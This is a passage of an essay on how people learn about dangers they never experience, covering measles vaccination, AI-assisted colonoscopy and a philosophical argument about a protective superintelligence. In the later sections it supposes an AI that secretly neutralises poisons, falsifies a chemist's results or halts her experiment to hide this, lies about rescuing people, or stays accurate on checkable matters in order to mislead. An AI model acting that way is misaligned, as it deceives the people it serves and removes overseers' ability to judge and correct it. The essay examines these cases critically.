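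The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 285 measles cases in 2024 and more than 2,000 in 2025, the most in over thirty years. Three people died in 2025. About nine in ten patients either had not been vaccinated or did not know whether they had. An outbreak in Texas reached 762 cases before it ended in August 2025, and one in South Carolina surpassed it in January 2026. The country had recorded more than 1,000 further cases by early March 2026. Canada, where measles had not spread continuously since 1998, lost its measles-free status in November 2025.

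Forgetting does not explain the timing of the fall in measles vaccination very well. Measles had been rare in the United States for decades, yet about 95 per cent of children starting kindergarten in 2019–20 had had both doses of the vaccine. By 2024–25, about 92.5 per cent had. If the cause were parents forgetting what measles does, vaccination should have fallen gradually as the generation that remembered it grew old. A drop within five years suggests something else changed, and the obvious candidates are the disruption of the Covid-19 pandemic and the arguments over vaccines that came with it.

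The time since the last big measles epidemics does not explain where the Texas outbreak began either. It began in Gaines County, where nearly a fifth of kindergarten children had exemptions from vaccination requirements, compared with fewer than 4 per cent nationally. Those epidemics were no longer ago for parents there than for parents in Dallas. Many of the first patients belonged to a close-knit Mennonite community in which vaccination was uncommon.

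The parents of one of the two Texas children who died said in a filmed interview that they still opposed the vaccine, even though they had watched the disease kill their daughter. Seeing the harm again, even this directly, may not be enough to change the minds of people who distrust a vaccine this much. Other Texan parents did respond to the outbreak, and more of them had their babies vaccinated early. But health officials in the affected areas were also recommending early doses, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from fear rather than official advice.

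Families in many poorer countries know measles from experience. The World Health Organization estimates that it killed about 95,000 people worldwide in 2024, mostly young children who had missed one or both vaccine doses. Parents who fear measles may still be unable to protect their children from it where there is war, clinics are few or vaccine supplies are unreliable.

Complacency may still play some part, since parents who have never seen measles may be easier to persuade that the vaccine is the greater danger. But vaccination rates don't measure how dangerous parents think the disease is. A parent may decline the vaccine because they think measles is mild, which is false, or because they think their child is unlikely to catch it, which is true as long as nearly everyone else vaccinates. Like the diner's trust in toadstools that an AI keeps neutralising, the second belief is true only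 while the protection lasts, and here the protection fails if enough people act on the belief.

### Doctors who work with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Since about 2021, many clinics have used AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

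*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics in the three months before and the three months after the clinics began using AI on some days. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after, a drop of about a fifth. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most.

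They suspect that doctors who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to work without it. That would be a change in attention rather than a loss of ability, and a doctor might recover from it quickly.

The fall in detection rates could have other explanations. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists instead. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those that used AI. The doctors were therefore busier and may have been seeing patients with fewer adenomas. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the biggest falls, perhaps partly because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

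The results from examinations with AI are the hardest to explain by deskilling. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of these patients, compared with 28.4 per cent when they worked without help before the software arrived. If the patients had stayed the same and the AI was useful, the rate should have risen, unless the doctors had become much worse even while using it. A change in the patients would explain both falls more simply. The average number of advanced (more dangerous) adenomas found per examination did not change.

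Two other studies have found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one hospital from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Across 4,712 examinations, unaided performance did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring. But doctors also get better with practice, which could have hidden a small loss of skill.

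Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, took the AI away again. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors did a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after they lost it. (Yuichi Mori worked on the Polish study too.) The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

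| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after using the software than before. This study is a better test than the Polish one because it followed the same doctors through all three stages and lasted longer. It is still small, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a drop of about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp to a slight improvement. The software had made no clear difference to them while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it.

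On the present evidence, AI has not been shown to make experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy, though a modest effect is still possible.

Even if it did, doctors would be losing a skill rather than knowledge of consequences. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma still knows that adenomas can become cancer and why it matters to look carefully. Few doctors learned this from their own mistakes, because a patient whose growth they missed may develop cancer years later and go to a different hospital. Most learned it from teachers and from large studies of other people's patients.

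Knowing the consequences of a disease doesn't guarantee skill at detecting it, or vice versa. A young doctor who has never seen measles may know exactly how it kills and still fail to recognise the rash, while someone with steady hands and sharp eyes may not know what a growth will turn into. Swinburne's argument depends only on knowledge of consequences, since a person can be responsible for neglecting a danger without being especially good at detecting it. Loss of skill is a practical problem, because people may need it when the technology fails.

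Colonoscopy software also gives doctors some feedback they would not otherwise get. When it marks a growth the doctor missed, the doctor learns of a mistake that might have stayed hidden for years. This may be why the less experienced Norwegian doctors did at least as well afterwards as before, though the study could not show that they had learned anything lasting.

### What took the place of experience

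Descriptions worked best as a substitute for experience when people needed to know a general fact. Patients who had never felt pain could rate described injuries as well as anyone else, and doctors know what adenomas do without having watched them grow. Descriptions were much less useful for noticing a particular injury as it happened. For example, the woman whose gloves were melting knew all about burns, but that did not help her notice what was happening.

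Warnings also did not reliably change what people did. Brand's patients had accurate warnings and switched them off. Czech settlers probably had stories about floods, and sometimes chronicles, but built by the river anyway. In both cases the danger was occasional or slow, and the benefit of ignoring it was immediate.

Routines and rules have worked better here because they don't depend on people feeling afraid at the right moment. A leprosy patient can check her feet every evening without imagining an ulcer. American schools made vaccination a normal condition of enrolment and kept it at about 95 per cent, even though most of the children's parents had never seen measles. For several decades this worked about as well as memories of the disease could have.

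However, rules can fail in ways that memories do not. If one old man forgets a flood, his neighbours may still remember it, but if an official map leaves out the danger behind a levee, everyone who relies on the map makes the same mistake. A school vaccination requirement also protects children only if parents accept it. Parents who distrust the people who made the rule ask for exemptions, and they may have no other reason to think the disease is dangerous.

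## Does the argument apply to a superintelligence?

A protective AI would differ from Swinburne's God in ways that affect nearly every step of his argument. People would have built it, so most of them would know it existed. It would arrive after thousands of years of recorded injuries, and it would not have given anyone life. No well-known version of the argument concerns AI, and there is little published debate about which premises carry over, so this section relies on analysis.

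The nearest published work is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It proposes that a superintelligence should start from what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knew this could tell Fred, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. The helper could also let Fred open the empty box, so that he takes more care next time.

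Moving the diamond is a form of hidden prevention. Fred gets what he wanted and never finds out he guessed wrong. If the helper does this every time, Fred will come to think he is very good at guessing. Yudkowsky uses the example to define what helping someone means and doesn't pursue the point about learning.

### Being told by something people know exists

Swinburne objects that if God openly answered people's questions, his existence would become too evident. This objection does not apply to an AI that everyone already knows about. If someone asked it what toadstools do, the answer would reveal nothing new about its existence. An AI could therefore use Stump's alternative and simply give people the knowledge.

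People also would not have to regard a protective AI as perfectly good, the way Swinburne thinks they would regard an informant who controlled their lives. The AI would control much of what happened to them, but they would know that engineers had built it and could have made mistakes.

A different version of the worry may still apply to a protective AI, which would have to watch people at least as closely as the mother in Swinburne's nursery example watches her son. People might not care whether the AI approved of them, but they would care whether it was going to stop them. If it blocked every murder, nobody who knew this would be seriously tempted to commit one. People would lose the choice because the AI intervened, so an AI that only answered questions would not take it away.

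An AI could try to avoid this by hiding how much it does. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky considers an AI that says it will not rescue people but rescues them anyway, so that they keep making an effort. He thinks a superintelligence might get away with this, but that people want to steer their own lives, not merely believe that they do. Swinburne's Principle of Honesty would forbid God from deceiving people this way, but an AI would be bound by such a principle only if its builders succeeded in giving it one.

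Telling people everything would also deprive them of the chance to find things out, which Swinburne values. An AI that could answer any question about poisons would leave toxicologists with little to discover. Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) discusses the broader question of what purpose people would have if technology had solved their practical problems. But toxicologists would lose their discoveries because the AI knew so much, even if it never saved anybody. They might keep some of them if the AI waited for people to try a problem before giving the answer.

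### The record of past harm

The accidents that Swinburne's regress requires have already happened with toadstools, cyanide, rabies and asbestos, so a protective AI would not have to let anyone else fall ill to establish their harmful effects.

Swinburne prefers recent cases, partly because conditions change. How much this matters depends on the danger. A virus can change in a few years, but there is no particular reason to expect toadstool poison to affect people differently a century from now. People could also check whether conditions had changed without checking what happened to people who ate toadstools. If toadstools still contain the same poison in the same amounts, and human livers still work the same way, the old cases remain good evidence.

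The record contains nothing about substances that people have yet to invent. Suppose builders start using a new insulation whose fibres would scar the lungs after thirty years, as asbestos does, and the AI secretly repairs the damage. Nobody falls ill, so builders put the insulation in every house. If the AI then fails, a whole population has the fibres in its lungs, and doctors have never seen a case of the disease. The early deaths from asbestos at least showed people that they should stop using it.

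The AI could prevent this by telling the builders what it expects the fibres to do. Scientists could test the fibres on samples of lung tissue, so the builders would not have to rely entirely on the AI's word. Even Swinburne's claim that nobody can predict pain without evidence about pain has less force here, because doctors already know a great deal about which injuries hurt. The claim would still apply to, for example, a device that acted directly on the brain and produced a sensation nobody had ever had.

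The premise that knowledge requires harm is therefore no longer relevant to old dangers. With new dangers, people would usually rely on a prediction instead of evidence from people who had been harmed, and they would need some way to tell whether the prediction was right.

### Who may let people suffer

A protective AI could not claim the right that Swinburne says God has as people's creator, because neither the AI nor its builders created the people it protects. It would have no more right to let a child eat a toadstool so that onlookers would learn from it than a lifeguard has to let a swimmer drown so that others would respect the current.

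The AI can ask people whether they want its protection, an option God lacked because he had yet to create them. An adult who understands the danger can agree to go without protection. Any right the AI had to let that adult come to harm would then come from their consent, and it would not extend to their children or to neighbours who might catch a disease from them.

A protective AI would not necessarily have to prevent every harm it can. Governments could stop people from climbing mountains, but mostly they don't, even though some climbers die every year. They allow it because the decision belongs to the climbers. Other climbers learn from the deaths, but that is a by-product and not the reason for allowing climbing. An AI could allow some risks on the same grounds, without needing any of the rights that Swinburne claims for God.

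### Learning about nature or about the AI

People living under a protective AI could easily mistake its intentions for natural processes. Swinburne says that all predictions are about one or the other, and that regularities in nature help people predict the future only if they are simple enough to recognise.

Suppose a wood has two kinds of toadstool. The brown kind causes a day of stomach pain, and the white kind kills. A protective AI lets people have stomach pains but secretly neutralises anything fatal. Villagers who learn only from experience will find that brown toadstools make people ill and that white ones are good to eat. They will wrongly conclude that the brown kind is more dangerous, even though all their predictions about what happens to people who eat each kind come true.

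The villagers have learned the AI's policy, which is to allow stomach pain and prevent death, but they think they have learned about toadstools. If the AI began to prevent stomach pain as well, they would conclude that brown toadstools were no longer poisonous. If the AI stopped working, they would go on picking the white toadstools, which can kill.

A policy can also be much more complicated than a law of nature. The AI might neutralise white toadstools for children and for adults who ate them by mistake, but not for adults who had read a warning and ate them anyway. Researchers who did not know this would find that white toadstools killed only adults who had read a warning, and could spend years looking for a biological reason. Mawson's cyanide, which kills only when somebody gives it with intent to kill, would puzzle them in the same way.

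But the researchers could find evidence of the protection. If the AI neutralises the poison in people's stomachs, the toadstools in the laboratory still contain it, and a chemist can watch it kill human cells in a dish. She will want to know why it never hurts the villagers. To keep its secret, the AI would have to falsify her results or stop her experiment. Hiding the protection from scientists therefore takes far more deception than hiding it only from the people who eat the toadstools.

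The AI would avoid all this by breeding the poison out of white toadstools. The chemist's results would then agree with the villagers' experience, because the toadstools really would be harmless. Anyone who studied them would be studying nature, although the AI had changed it.

Yudkowsky prefers this kind of help for related reasons. In 2004 he suggested that a superintelligence should set a few background rules rather than manage the details of each person's life. People should be able to learn all the rules in a reasonable time and use them to predict what will happen. In *Free to Optimize* he observes that people learn how gravity works and design aeroplanes accordingly, rather than praying to it, because they know that gravity applies without exception. An earlier essay, *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), describes a superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background,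 and finally vanishes when nobody needs it.

He also explains why the AI's policy matters even when the AI does very little. Suppose an AI ensures that a man has at least $1 million. It predicts that he will earn $999,750 by himself, so it gives him $250. But if he had done nothing, the AI would have given him the whole million, so his work made no difference to the total. An AI that gave him $1 million at the start, whatever he was going to earn, would give him far more, but every dollar he earned would still make him a dollar richer.

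An AI that guarantees that no meal ever poisons anyone is like the first of these. The diners stay well however careless the cook is. If the AI instead gave every household a much better antidote, the cook's care would still matter, because careful cooks would need the antidote less often. People could also see from their own experience that care was worthwhile.

Some dangers are hard to remove by changing the background rules. A commenter on *Free to Optimize* objected that the rules people would want might be so complicated that applying them would take something like intelligence. A rule that makes toadstools harmless is simple, but a rule that lets fire burn logs and not children is much harder, because fire is useful for the same reason that it is dangerous. With fire, knives and deep water, the AI would have to either decide case by case or leave some of the danger in place. Yudkowsky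 thinks programmers should not build his preference for background rules into an AI, because it is only his guess about what people would want.

### Three uses of the knowledge

People living under a protective AI could use knowledge of the effects of toadstools to choose between helping and harming each other, to look after themselves if the protection failed or ended, and to judge whether the AI was right to intervene.

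**Choosing between good and bad.** If the AI prevents every poisoning, nobody can choose whether to poison anyone, however much they know about toadstools. Swinburne counts a failed attempt to make somebody suffer as a moral evil, so a poisoner whose toadstools the AI neutralised would still have done wrong. But people cannot seriously try to do what they know to be impossible, so once everyone knows that the AI stops all poisonings, serving toadstools to an enemy would express hostility but would not be an attempt to poison them.

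An AI that prevents only serious harm would leave people many smaller choices, such as whether to lie, break a promise or neglect a friend. They could still learn the effects of these acts from experience. Someone who opposes total prevention on Swinburne's grounds should therefore object mainly to the loss of serious choices, which people would lack however much they knew about the consequences.

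**Coping without the AI.** Even if people have no use for the knowledge now, they would need it if the AI failed. Its value depends on how likely that is. Suppose an AI prevents 10,000 fatal poisonings a year in some country, and each year has a 1 per cent chance of failing for the whole year. In a year without it, poisoning would kill 10,000 people if everyone still knew what was poisonous, but 50,000 if people had forgotten. Remembering would save 40,000 lives in such a year, or 400 lives a year on average.

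These numbers are invented, but they show how to set a limit on the deaths allowed. If only real deaths could preserve the knowledge, and nothing mattered except the number of deaths, it would be worth letting up to 400 people a year die, which is 4 per cent of the deaths that the AI prevents. If books and training could preserve nine-tenths of the benefit, the limit would fall to 40. A higher chance of failure would raise the limit. But the risk of failure would justify leaving things as they were before the AI only if failure was very likely or forgetting was far more deadly than in this example.

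A planned end to the protection would be easier to cope with than a sudden failure. If people knew that Yudkowsky's superintelligence would vanish in ten years, they could spend the last of those years relearning what it had protected them from. They would have less to learn if it had removed dangers than if it had been stopping accidents one at a time.

**Judging the AI.** Suppose the villagers have gathered a certain mushroom for centuries, and the AI stops them. It says the mushroom slightly raises the risk of liver disease in old age, which nobody in the village has noticed. The AI may well be right, since villagers would miss such a small, slow effect. It may also be wrong, or the effect may be real and the villagers would still rather have the mushrooms.

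To decide between these possibilities, the villagers need to know how dangerous the mushroom is. If the AI stops everyone from eating it, they will never see another case that might help them find out. The AI can disclose what it believes and why, but the villagers are trying to assess that belief.

### Whether the AI's word is enough

Swinburne requires testimony to start with somebody who knows the fact in another way, but when an AI reports that a toadstool would have killed a diner, neither the AI nor anyone else has seen that happen. The AI has detected the poison and predicted that it would kill. People could test the leftovers for the poison, but they can check the prediction only against other cases.

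Relying on the AI's word is often good enough for choosing and coping. Most people already avoid toadstools because somebody told them to, and a reliable AI would be a better informant than most. Relying on its word is harder to justify when the question is whether the AI itself is reliable. An AI with a mistaken idea of what is dangerous would sincerely report that its interventions were justified, and asking it again would not provide an independent check.

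If the AI's forecasts of storms, harvests and mild illnesses came true for years, the villagers would have some reason to believe what it said about the mushroom. But Swinburne doubts inborn beliefs that people have tested only on good effects, and the same doubt applies here. People can test a protective AI only on the harms it lets happen, so its record would be weakest for the serious harms it always prevents. An AI that wanted to mislead people could also be accurate about everything they could check.

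Yudkowsky says that people should not trust anything in such a system until they see that it works better than they do. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the future a superintelligence was about to bring about and either approve it or shut the system down. But he says the judge might reject a good future. An American in 1800 who was shown the year 2000 might have been horrified by much of it, including marriages between black and white people, which would have disgusted even most abolitionists. So the judge could know the consequences exactly and still make the wrong decision.

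Some AI companies already plan for the possibility that a model's values or beliefs are wrong. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It warns that training could give a model harmful values or mistaken views. It asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even when Claude is confident that it is right, so that people can find and correct such flaws.

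Such a rule is useful only if the people in charge can recognise a mistake. If the villagers had learned everything they knew about mushrooms from the AI, they might have the power to overrule it but very little basis for deciding when to. Of the three uses, this one most requires evidence that does not come from the AI. A few independent laboratories could provide enough, if other people trusted them.

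### What developers' rules say about harm and choice

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the rules for its AI models around five values, which include minimising harm and supporting human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI defines minimising harm as keeping within firm safety limits and taking account of the foreseeable results of the model's actions. It defines supporting agency as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves".

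Preventing harm secretly would be hard to reconcile with that definition, since people cannot understand a danger that the AI conceals. It would also conflict with the value of honesty, which, according to Newsroom America, requires a model to be truthful about what it does.

OpenAI's new rules on paternalism, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), allow a model to help a user reconsider something they may regret, such as sending an angry email. But the model should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Askell and colleagues similarly want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to care about their long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic.

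An AI that followed these rules would presumably tell a diner that her toadstool was poisonous, and perhaps ask whether she had thought about it. It would not silently neutralise the poison on the assumption that she would thank it later. However, the rules are mainly for assistants that people have asked for help. They give less guidance about a system that watches over people who have not asked for anything, and that may have only a second to act.

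Neither company says its models always follow the rules. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may fall short of what they describe. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and do not show a model what to do in difficult cases. One difficult case would be an adult who has read the warning and still wants to eat a deadly toadstool.

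Yudkowsky thinks that great power changes what respect for choice requires. A human friend should normally give way when Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees. But Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between shooting Fred and giving him a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous and then grants it anyway. This comparison is persuasive when somebody needs the AI's help to do something fatal, but its implications are less clear for the diner, who can eat a toadstool without help.

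### Ways to keep people informed

A protective AI could do several things to preserve people's knowledge of danger.

| Response | Benefit | Cost | What people still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing preventions | Nearly all the evidence that accidents would have provided, if the AI is accurate | Less privacy for the people rescued, and more reports than anyone can read | Evidence that does not come from the AI |
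| Simulating outcomes | Practice in making decisions, and a vivid idea of what could happen | Time and some distress | Evidence that does not come from the AI |
| Allowing small, reversible harms | Real feedback, which also tests the AI's forecasts | Pain, sometimes for people who never agreed to it | Evidence about deadly, permanent or slow harms |
| Letting informed adults accept risks | Some serious choices, and results that others can learn from | Some deaths, and losses for the families | Evidence about people unlike those who take the risks |
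| Running trials with people's consent | The most direct test of whether the AI's warnings are true | Injuries to volunteers | Evidence about harms too rare or too terrible to test |

Disclosure is the easiest response, but someone whose overdose the AI has stopped may not want the neighbours to hear about it, and a person who gets twenty reports a day will stop reading them. The AI could deal with both problems by publishing yearly totals for each danger and giving people the details of their own cases when they ask.

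Simulations could make the reports harder to ignore, since people respond more to a near miss when they notice how bad it could have been. But a simulation is only as accurate as the model behind it. If the AI is wrong that the village mushroom causes fatal liver disease, its simulation will still be convincing when it shows villagers dying of it. Independent scientists could build simulations from old medical records, which would be less detailed but would give the villagers something to compare with the AI's.

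Small harms give people evidence that the AI has not produced, just as opening the empty box does for Fred. An AI could let people have the stomach pain from brown toadstools, so that they learn from experience that toadstools can make them ill. That experience alone would leave them falsely believing that white toadstools are safe, so the AI would also have to tell them about the white ones. Asbestosis has no small, early version to learn from. People might also opt out of any small harm that they could avoid too easily, as leprosy patients did when they switched off an artificial pain signal that got in their way.

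Letting adults accept risks gives them back some of the serious choices that Swinburne values. But people can accept a risk only if they know what it is, and they may have to learn about a new danger from the AI. Someone who doubts the AI's warning and eats the mushroom to prove it wrong has not really agreed to be poisoned. If only young, healthy villagers take the risk, their results can also mislead others by making the mushroom look safer than it would be for their grandparents.

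Researchers could correct this by running trials and choosing at random which volunteers go without protection. A trial that tests only whether the AI's alarms are real can be quite small. Suppose volunteers pick 29 alarms at random and ask the AI not to act on them. If illness follows in all 29 cases, they can be 95 per cent confident that at least 90 per cent of such alarms are real. This trial would be reasonable if the illness were a stomach ache, but not if it were fatal.

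For serious dangers, the AI could act later instead of not acting at all. It could wait until a volunteer showed the first signs of poisoning and then cure them. People would see that the danger was real, and nobody would have to die. This would be too risky with any poison that did its damage before symptoms appeared, unless the AI could also reverse the damage.

None of this would settle the argument about the village mushroom quickly. The AI could exempt half of the willing households from the ban and compare them with the rest, but the liver disease would take decades to appear. Unless the villagers had good medical records from before the ban, they would have to decide whether to trust the AI long before the results came in.
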